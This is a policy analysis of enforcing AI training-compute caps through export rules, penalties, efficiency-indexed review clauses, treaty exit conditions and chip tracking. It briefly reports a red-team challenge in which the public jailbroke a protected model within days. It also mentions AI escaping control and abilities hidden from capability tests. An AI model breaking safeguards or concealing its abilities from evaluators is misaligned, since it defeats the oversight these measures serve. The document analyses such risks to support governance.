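**Existing operators.** Data centres already supplying "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose or say which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. In May, BIS had told genuine operators they could keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's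 *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

BIS also claims that some of these operators have been breaking the law since 2023, and it urges violators to report themselves. An older rule requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Many companies had understood the rule to cover only direct buyers. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) that an agency must give fair notice before it punishes anyone under a changed interpretation, so fines for past rentals could fail in court.

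A data centre needs no licence if it supplies covered companies only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and the supplier reports the arrangement. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Such a customer could say that it uses the chips only to recommend videos, and BIS would have to find out whether it also uses them to train language models. Any training cap with exemptions based on purpose would create the same problem.

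Enforcement will also depend on staff and political will. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will judge them case by case, without published criteria. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all. A week after the department issued the rule, President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and espionage.

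### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For years it told cloud companies that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Congress appeared to accept this reading. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act* states that BIS was "not authorized" under its regulations at the time to license or penalise remote access. The bill it assesses would add that power. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law.

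WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. Congress's failure to pass the bill doesn't settle the question, since Congress sometimes confirms a power that an agency already has. BIS's best argument is that it is still licensing chips. The 2018 Act lets it control what buyers do with exported goods, and export regulations already define a "transfer" to include a change of use within a foreign country. This argument is stronger for new shipments than for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and now sells only computing time. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

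A company may find it hard to bring the challenge. The 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a court might consider the question only after BIS had tried to punish someone.

A larger obstacle to building a training cap on this rule is that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. A Chinese company can rent chips there without a licence, and an American developer can train there as it likes. To cap domestic training, Congress would need to pass a new statute that expressly regulates the use of computing power.

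### Which penalties would deter a large developer

Existing laws and bills include several kinds of penalty, most of them for something other than exceeding a training limit. The last column applies each penalty to a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1.5 billion |
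| S. 2938 | At least $1 million for each day of the violation | At least $365 million for a full year |
| US export law | For wilful violations, up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison; civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction | Depends on the transaction |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison, 10-year industry bans and the "corporate death penalty" | Possibly the whole company |

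The daily fine in S. 2938 would be the weakest deterrent if it were copied unchanged into a cap. A developer with 10,000 H100s would need 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP and owe at least $29 million, while a richer one with 100,000 would finish in three days and owe as little as $3 million. A drafter could correct this by providing that *the violation continues until the developer has deleted the model and every copy it controls*.

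The EU's maximum fine is much larger but may still be worth paying. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s costs about $1.4 billion, so a $1.5 billion fine would roughly double the cost. A company that expected the model to earn $10 billion would still profit. If it also thought it had an even chance of escaping detection, the fine would have to exceed $20 billion, or 40% of its revenue, to remove the expected gain. American courts might reduce such a fine under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. The Supreme Court also held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, so a US regulator, unlike the European Commission, may be unable to impose large fines by itself.

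Prison is harder than a fine to treat as a business cost because shareholders cannot bear it for the person convicted. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A ban may deter researchers nearly as well as prison, because it would shut them out of many lawful jobs. But these penalties deter only people who think a prosecutor could prove their part in the decision, which is another reason to have a named officer certify each training run.

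The "corporate death penalty" normally means forcing a company to dissolve. A government might hesitate to use it on a company that employs thousands of people and supplies the armed forces. Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and had already lost its clients when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Dissolution also leaves the company's model in existence, and creditors would want to sell it along with the chips.

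Forfeiture deals with that problem by transferring the illegal model, the chips and the profits to the state. The summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention forfeiture. It provides for the supervised destruction of superintelligence, but a model can exceed a compute limit without being superintelligent, so a cap should expressly require deletion of any model trained above it. Deletion has a precedent as a remedy. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos.

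The threat of losing the model and of prison for senior officers would probably deter a large developer more than any of the fines. The company would lose the money it spent on training, and the officers who approved the spending could not pass a prison sentence on to anyone else. Fines remain useful for late declarations and poor records, where prison would be far too harsh and prosecutors would rarely seek it.

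### Legal weak points at home

**Delegation.** A legislature may want an agency to set or adjust the limit, but if violators can go to prison, the agency is then deciding what counts as a crime. US courts generally accept this if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, partly because the law required specific findings before a drug could be added.

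The two US bills differ on how the threshold can be changed. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 lets the Energy Department replace the threshold of 10^26 operations only with Congress's approval. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust its 10^25 threshold each year. The second approach is more flexible but easier to challenge, so a statute that takes it should list the findings the secretary must make, such as evidence that smaller models have acquired a named dangerous ability.

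A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague in the United States if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing provision on crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury" because judges could not apply it consistently. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence is open to the same objection. Courts would have to decide, for example, which systems someone could "easily" modify to match human performance. The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, which might include any good programming assistant.

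A compute limit gives much clearer notice, provided the law also says which operations count. Developers must still estimate how much compute a run will use, and the estimate may be wrong. A developer that planned a run at 95% of the limit with a 30% margin of error might be reckless if the run exceeded the limit. If it had kept its upper estimate below the limit, it should have a defence.

**Speech.** A developer could also argue that a cap restricts its freedom of expression. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A limit on the number of operations should be easier to defend than a rule on what models may write, because it applies whatever the model is meant to express. The government would still have to show that the limit serves an important interest.

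### Subsidiaries and relocation

A company could put a risky training run in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt if the regulator found out. A fine based on turnover would be small unless the law used the turnover of the whole corporate group. The group should also register its clusters together, so that it cannot divide a cluster among its subsidiaries.

The ultimate-parent test handles a simple chain of ownership but not a joint venture with several owners. A drafter can address this by adding up the owners' shares, as another US export rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, does. It extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm that one or more of them own by at least 50% in total, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). If two blacklisted companies own 30% and 25% of another company,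 the restrictions apply to that company too. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule after six weeks and scheduled it to return on 10 November 2026. A cap should both add up owners' shares and test for control, since a company can run a joint venture while owning less than half of it.

Relocation is harder to prevent. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so the cap has to expressly cover American companies, the foreign subsidiaries they control and American citizens abroad. Even then, founders could resign, give up their citizenship and start again in a country without a cap.

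The United States has some influence over companies that leave because its export rules cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The November rule kept that provision. A government could refuse export licences to any data centre that trained above the limit, wherever it was. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to write licensing risks into their loan terms for data centres, and lenders might add to the pressure by writing a training limit into those terms too.

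But the November rule also removed the export control on the parameters of the most advanced models, which BIS had never enforced. A developer facing a domestic cap could send a partly trained model to a foreign affiliate and finish the run there. A statute could prohibit this in one sentence: *No one may send a model, its parameters or its training code abroad for training that this Act would prohibit at home.* The ban would have to take effect as soon as the legislature announced the cap, because a company could copy the parameters abroad in hours and move its engineers later.

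## Writing the review clause

A compute cap needs a procedure for changing its limit, because each year developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. A limit that is strict when it takes effect may be lax two years later, even if everyone complies. The drafter has to decide how the limit changes and, separately, how the whole regime ends.

### Why a fixed number loosens

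Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. If a new method reaches the same test scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods:

effective compute = actual FLOP × (yearly gain)^years

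Faster chips let more people afford a training run at the limit, but 10^24 operations train the same model on a new chip as on an old one.

The table shows what happens to a cap of 10^24 FLOP if its first review comes after two years. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 to 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after two years, as a multiple of the cap | Equivalent run with the original methods |
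|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 times | 36 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 16 times | 256 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60 times | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

A drafter can't know what the cap will permit without knowing which row applies. A lawful run at the end of 2028 would be equivalent to a run using today's methods and about a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute at the lowest rate, or more than three times Astra's compute at the highest.

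The cap also starts to loosen before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues, who proposed a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in November 2025, expect models trained at that threshold to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement enters into force. Thirteen months after their proposal, at yearly gains of three to six times, the equivalent limit would be between about 1.4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators should therefore recalculate the number on the day the treaty enters into force.

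To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by the yearly efficiency gain every year. A limit of 10^24 would then fall to 10^22 in a little over four years if the gain were threefold, or about two and a half years if it were sixfold. The MIRI agreement requires no monitoring below 10^22. Lowering the limit gains time, but the limit would eventually cover hardware that officials cannot realistically track.

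### Where the rates come from

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used more than 200 results to compare how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The estimated halving time ranged from about 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3 times.

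That study measured only text prediction, so it misses much of the recent progress from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Anson Ho, combined many tests of practical ability into a single scale and estimated the gain at around sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. This is closer to what a regulator needs to measure, since the parties to a cap care about what a model can do.

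The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement. He estimated that the compute needed to match a level of ability that a larger model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Some of that gain comes from distilling the larger model, whose own compute is not counted in the smaller model's total.

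These rates come from an industry without a cap, and a cap could change them. Developers could keep distilling Astra's abilities into smaller models unless the law restricted that, but no larger model would follow Astra, so catching up would probably slow down.

Some improvements also matter mainly at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and other published results explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. They conclude that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP is far above the size of their experiments, so it might slow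 progress much less than those experiments suggest.

However, a company that cannot scale up has a strong incentive to put its staff and idle chips into better algorithms, and it can still run thousands of small experiments under a limit on single runs. AI systems that do research could speed up this work further. The MIRI agreement includes restrictions on algorithmic research to prevent this, but nobody has tried them and inspectors may find them hard to check. A review clause should use measured algorithmic gains and not assume that they will slow down.

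### How existing texts change their numbers

Drafters can choose from several models, but only the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a long record of tightening a numerical limit.

| Text | Who can change the number | When | Further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | European Commission | When necessary | Parliament or the Council can block the change |
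| Sanders–Casar bill | Secretary of the new AI department | Every year | None reported |
| S. 2938 | US Energy Secretary proposes | At any time | Congress must pass a joint resolution |
| Miotti's draft treaty | An agency the parties have yet to create | Yearly conferences review the threshold | No voting rule in the articles on review |
| MIRI agreement | Technical body updates thresholds | As technology develops | The Executive Council can modify the agreement |
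| Montreal Protocol | Meeting of the parties | After scientific assessments at least every four years | None for existing substances |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Not the review conference | Conference every five years | Amendments need ratification |

The EU can change its compute threshold by delegated act, a measure by which the Commission amends details of a law that Parliament and the Council have passed. The Commission first consults member states' experts, and then Parliament or the Council has three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. This procedure is reasonable for a technical figure, but Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and as leading models grow, that could easily mean raising it. Raising the threshold of a reporting rule spares small developers excessive paperwork, but raising a cap in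 the same way would allow the larger models it was meant to prevent.

The Standard mentions no criteria for the yearly adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill. If the bill has none, a secretary who disliked the pause could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 at the first review, and the pause would then cover almost nothing.

S. 2938 has the opposite flaw. The Energy Secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the test results and propose strategies that account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. But the secretary's new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which would require passage by both chambers and either the president's signature or a veto override. Congress could receive seven annual reports that the 10^26 threshold was out of date without ever voting on a new definition.

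Miotti writes in the summary of his draft treaty that the thresholds will need to fall over time. The articles are weaker, because they have the parties meet each year to "review" the Moratorium Threshold and discuss changes but give the power to adjust it to the future agency. If negotiations over the agency failed, the parties could keep discussing the threshold, but no body would have clear authority to change it.

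The NPT has the same weakness in a milder form. Its review conferences can assess compliance and recommend steps, but they cannot change the treaty's obligations. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and binds only the states that ratify it. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. This is tolerable for the NPT because its main promise, never to acquire a weapon, does not weaken with time the way a compute limit does.

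The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent. When parties tighten the schedule for a chemical already on its lists, the change binds all of them without ratification, including any that voted against it. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the other countries. The original text required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties replaced that with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. They have adopted these changes by consensus, and the possibility of a vote may have helped them reach it.

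The comparison has limits. The chemical industry was developing substitutes, so most governments lost little by tightening the schedule, while a lower compute cap takes something valuable from every developer. The ozone problem also moved slowly enough for a slow procedure. A proposed adjustment must reach the parties six months before they meet, and it normally takes effect six months after they are formally notified. At a sixfold yearly gain, a year's delay would cancel a sixfold reduction in the cap.

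### Who decides, on what evidence and how often

Estimating efficiency is a technical task, but deciding how much risk to accept is political. The Montreal Protocol sensibly separates the two, with expert panels publishing assessments and governments voting on the limits. A compute treaty could have a technical office estimate the efficiency gain and a council of governments decide whether to depart from that estimate. The MIRI agreement comes close to this. MIRI's *Summary* assigns updates of key thresholds to the technical body and changes to the agreement itself to the Executive Council.

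The office could keep a private set of tests and record the least training compute that any declared run uses to reach a fixed score. If that figure fell from 6 × 10^23 FLOP one year to 10^23 the next, efficiency would have risen sixfold. Developers could distort the result by training on questions like those in the tests, or by holding back their best methods until after the review. The office therefore needs to replace its questions regularly and see the training code of approved runs. It will have to hire some staff from AI developers, because the people who understand these methods best mostly work there, but its staff should own no shares in those companies.

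The office should review the limit at least once a year. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the limit will be six times too loose after one year without a review and 36 times too loose after two. Reviews every six months would reduce the error to a factor of about 2.4, but the office would have little new evidence each time, and developers could hardly plan a large training run. A yearly review seems the better compromise, provided the office can act sooner if a model trained within the limit turns out to be dangerous.

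If the parties announce in January that the limit will drop in July, every developer that can will start a run at the old limit in February. The lower limit should therefore apply to new runs from the day of the proposal, while existing runs get a short period to finish. An increase can have a much longer notice period, because neighbouring countries and inspectors need time to prepare for larger models, and nobody can exploit the delay.

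### Why lowering and raising need different majorities

When governments cannot agree on a new compute cap, the old one normally stays in force. Under an ordinary law this favours neither side, but a fixed compute cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to block a decision. The outcome the review clause sets for a deadlock therefore matters more than the size of the majority it requires to change the cap.

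Setting the limit too high is also harder to undo than setting it too low, because somebody may train a dangerous model and copy its parameters to places no inspector knows about. If the limit is too low for a year, the parties go without some useful models, but developers can train them later. The review clause should therefore make it easy to lower the limit and require broad agreement to raise it.

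One way to do this is to lower the limit automatically by the measured gain unless a large majority votes for a smaller reduction. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a similar rule for trade disputes since 1995. A ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing state cannot block it alone. But a government can still get around an automatic procedure. From 2017, the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear cases. A losing state could then stall a ruling by appealing it. A treaty with an automatic reduction therefore has to specify what happens if the technical office has no staff.

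States without leading AI developers might keep lowering the limit to hurt states that have them, and the United States would be unlikely to join a treaty that allowed this. Drafters can reduce this risk by tying automatic reductions to measured efficiency gains, so that the limit continues to allow the level of capability the parties first agreed to. A deeper cut would require evidence that a model trained within the limit had shown a dangerous ability.

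In a council with only two members, such as the one the MIRI agreement would start with, a majority means both. The clause therefore can't require different majorities for raising and lowering the cap, but it can set different veto rules for each. Either member could insist on the technical body's reduction, while an increase would need both members to agree.

An American statute could get the same result by combining the two bills. The secretary would lower the limit by rule, after making findings listed by Congress, but would need a joint resolution to raise it. Congress could not copy the EU's arrangement, in which one institution can block a change alone, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber may not cancel an executive decision.

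The statute would also have to give effect to each new treaty limit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It ruled this way partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. It would help if Congress authorised the secretary in advance to issue a rule for each treaty change, and required that rule within 30 days of the change.

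### How a cap ends

Lowering the limit assumes that the danger remains. The parties also need to know what would let them relax or abolish the cap, and most proposals contain little about this. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined comparable treaties on arms and the environment and found that none contains criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. The treaties mostly cover how a state can leave early, which is a separate problem from deciding when everyone can safely stop.

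Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no provision on ending or leaving it can normally end only if all the parties consent, unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, and others might sign and then break the treaty when they changed their minds.

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four standards: how accurately they track the real risk, how easy they are to verify, whether they leave states enough control over their own policy, and whether they have some precedent. He ranks accuracy first and state control second. Progress in safety is the only condition he rates highly for accuracy. He rates a fixed time limit low, though it does well on verification and precedent.

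He recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation at the start. The organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, which would need the parties' approval. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. He would also let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

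Postponing the conditions is sensible, since five years of safety research under a cap would give the parties better evidence than they have now. But a government that wanted the cap to lapse could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke's recommendation also provides for relaxing the limit but not for lowering it in the meantime. If effective compute under a fixed limit grew sixfold each year, it would rise almost 7,800-fold in five years, so the cap might stop mattering well before it expired.

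**Time limits.** A fixed expiry date is hard to manipulate by changing the evidence, because anyone can check whether it has passed. Lobbying instead concentrates on renewal, and Finke points out that developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing for larger runs. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties extended it just before the deadline in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, none of which depended on whether nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

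A sunset clause should list which duties end, because careless wording can leave some in force by mistake. The testing programme in S. 2938 ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, but the ban on deploying an advanced model without taking part in the programme has no end date. Read literally, the ban would then forbid every deployment of an advanced model, though a court would probably treat it as lapsing too, since nobody can join a programme that has closed.

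**Safety criteria** test whether researchers can control more powerful models, which is what matters. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an established consensus that alignment methods work, alignment being the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is hard to decide whose consensus counts. Governments could appoint experts who already agree with them, and requiring unanimity would let one stubborn member veto release.

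A precise test would leave less room for argument but could be passed too early. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first result would have lifted the limit before the public challenge showed that the defence could be broken.

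The absence of serious accidents is an even weaker criterion. Finke notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted the cap removed could hide their incidents. Even an accurate record would show only that models below the limit were safe to use.

**Capability criteria** would replace the compute limit with a ban on models that have particular abilities, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out advanced cyberattacks. Developers could then train large but harmless models. But they would also choose how to prepare their models for the tests, and a model can fail to show an ability it has because its developer trained it to refuse or because the testers prompted it badly. Governments would also disagree about which commercially valuable abilities to forbid, so deadlock is likely.

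Capability tests are more useful for tightening a cap than for ending one. If a model breaks into a test network, it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have missed it. Test results can therefore justify lowering a cap promptly, but they fall well short of what raising one should require.

The pause that Sanders and Casar propose has a fourth kind of exit condition: the new department must be ready. According to the Standard, it must be "fully staffed". Few departments ever are, and Congress could prolong the pause by withholding money for salaries. Once the staff and the rules were in place, the pause would end even if no one had learned to control the models.

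Of these, published safety conditions are the best basis for relaxing a cap, provided the limit stays in force until the parties adopt them. A fixed date can still help if it only triggers a compulsory vote. Some governments will find an open-ended limit hard to accept and may sign only if they have a right to withdraw.

### A sample clause and one review

The following wording is for a treaty with a 15-member council and a technical office:

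1. *By 1 March each year, the Office shall publish its best estimate of the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has risen since the previous review.*
2. *Sixty days later, the training limit, the post-training limit and the monitoring threshold are divided by that factor. The Council may choose a smaller factor by a two-thirds vote of all members. It may choose a larger one by a simple majority if a model trained within the limit has shown a dangerous ability listed in Annex A.*
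3. *From publication, no one may start a run above the limit that the Office's estimate implies. A run already under way may continue under the old limit for 60 days.*
4. *If the Office publishes no estimate by 1 March, the factor is three.*
5. *The Council may raise the training limit only by a three-quarters vote of all members, after the Office has published evidence that the safety conditions in Annex B are satisfied. No increase may exceed threefold in one year or take effect within a year of the vote.*
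6. *The Council shall vote on Annex B within five years, and every year after that until it adopts one by a two-thirds vote. The training limit remains in force meanwhile.*
7. *This Treaty ends if the Council finds, by a three-quarters vote in two consecutive years, that the conditions in Annex B are satisfied without any limit on training.*

The factor of three in paragraph 4 is at the low end of the published estimates. It is high enough that a government gains little by leaving the office unstaffed, and low enough that an administrative failure would not shut down most lawful training.

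For example, a law might set a training limit of 10^25 FLOP, a post-training limit of 10^24 and a monitoring threshold of 10^23. If the office reports on 1 March that efficiency has risen sixfold in a year, the training limit will fall to about 1.7 × 10^24, the post-training limit to 1.7 × 10^23 and the monitoring threshold to 1.7 × 10^22.

Nine members of the council think the office has overestimated and propose dividing the limit by three instead of six, which would lower it to 3.3 × 10^24. They need ten votes, so the sixfold reduction goes ahead. If every reduction had required majority approval, the same nine could have kept the limit at 10^25.

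A company that planned to begin a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in April has to redesign it. Another is halfway through a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s and finishes in about two weeks. A third is halfway through a run of the same size on 2,000 H100s. It needs another 72 days but has only 60, so it must stop at about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and can keep the partly trained model.

Only developers with the newest methods can still train models as capable as those the cap allowed a year earlier. A university that has not kept up loses five-sixths of its compute, with no gain in efficiency to make up for it. The council could grant it a licensed exemption. Publishing the better methods would also help the university, but it would help anyone planning a secret run too.

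Lowering the limit at review also makes enforcement harder. At 40% utilisation, a group of 160 H100s would have needed five years to reach the old limit. To keep the same five-year margin under the new limit, which is six times lower, officials would have to register groups as small as about 27. After a second sixfold reduction, they would have to register groups of fewer than five. The parties would then have to find a way to slow algorithmic progress or accept that the cap was loosening.

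## Finding the chips and undeclared data centres

An authority can enforce a cap only on the chips it knows about, so it needs a register of advanced AI chips and a way to look for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over hunting for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can train one model together and partly because few companies make the chips.

### Building the register

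The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An authority with staff at these factories could register each chip as it leaves the production line. Sellers and buyers would separately report every later transfer. If a seller reported 5,000 chips and the buyer reported 4,200, they would have to account for the other 800.

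Each entry needs the chip's serial number, model, owner, site and main user. The authority can then calculate what is missing:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed under supervision − chips confirmed at declared sites

The calculation has to be extremely accurate to detect 1,000 missing chips, which would be about one in 20,000 of the world's stock. *How to Catch a GPU* puts that stock at 20.2 million advanced AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents. Public estimates are far too rough for that. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its figures come mainly from chip makers' revenue, reported prices and company disclosures, with an "Other" category for owners it cannot break down. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that an error about Oracle's chips, corrected in April 2026, had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

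Governments struggle to keep accurate inventories. In 1996 the US Energy Department reported that its physical inventory of plutonium was 2.8 tonnes short of the amount in its books, a gap of about 2.5% of all the plutonium it had ever acquired. Chips are easier to count because each one is a separate object with its own number, whereas plutonium can get stuck in pipes. But the authority has to work from a list of serial numbers rather than production totals.

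**Existing stock.** Chips sold before the law took effect are the hardest to register, since nobody recorded them at the factory for this purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the data centres that house only 15%. Old invoices would tell the authority who ought to be making a declaration. The law could provide: *Anyone who holds an AI chip above the listed performance must register its serial number and location within 60 days. After that, holding an unregistered chip is an offence, whatever its use.*

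Inspectors cannot physically examine every chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them, but they can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 0.1% are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Inspectors should make the sampled chips perform a test calculation rather than rely on labels alone. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, describes an alleged scheme in which smugglers used a hair dryer to peel stickers off genuine Nvidia products and put them on dummy servers for compliance officers to find.

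Inspectors also have to look for unlisted chips at declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspecting the parts of a data centre that supposedly contain no chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks for hidden rooms in new data centres.

Owners dispose of chips that fail or become obsolete, and they could report working chips as scrap. If owners retired 5% of the world's stock each year, a million chips would leave the register annually. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe dealt with a similar problem by specifying how parties had to cut up tanks and letting inspectors watch. A compute treaty should likewise keep a chip on the register until an inspector has recorded its serial number and seen it destroyed.

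### Location checks

Remote checks could replace some of these visits. Servers at known places send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers time the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai cannot pass for one in Singapore as long as its key stays secret.

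Scher and Thiergart regard the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think the method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with, or a second secure processor next to each chip. With this method, states would not have to admit inspectors for every check and might have to reveal only a chip's general location.

The main US bill on locating chips is the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that controlled chips have location verification before export. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence that a chip had been diverted. Early in 2026, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* counted dozens of related bills that Congress had not passed. Any still pending will lapse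 in January, as will the Sanders–Casar bill.

Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025. A buyer who intends to divert chips is unlikely to opt in, so it mostly helps honest owners keep track of their property. A compulsory version would cause diplomatic friction. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Parties to a treaty could examine the mechanism together, which would ease some of this suspicion. Like the November export rule, the Chip Security Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

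A location check does not reveal who is using a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a Chinese company that rented computing power from an Indonesian firm, on 32 server racks that the telecoms operator Indosat had acquired. A check would have found the racks in Indonesia, where their owner could legally keep them. The register therefore also needs the main user's name. The US export rule of November 2026 already requires suppliers to ask who the main user is for some foreign data centres.

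### Searching for undeclared sites

A large data centre is conspicuous because of the equipment it needs to get rid of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* uses equipment catalogues and American building surveys to examine what an observer could see at sites of three sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot because they use ordinary cooling equipment.

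| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Known data centres above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | Just over 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

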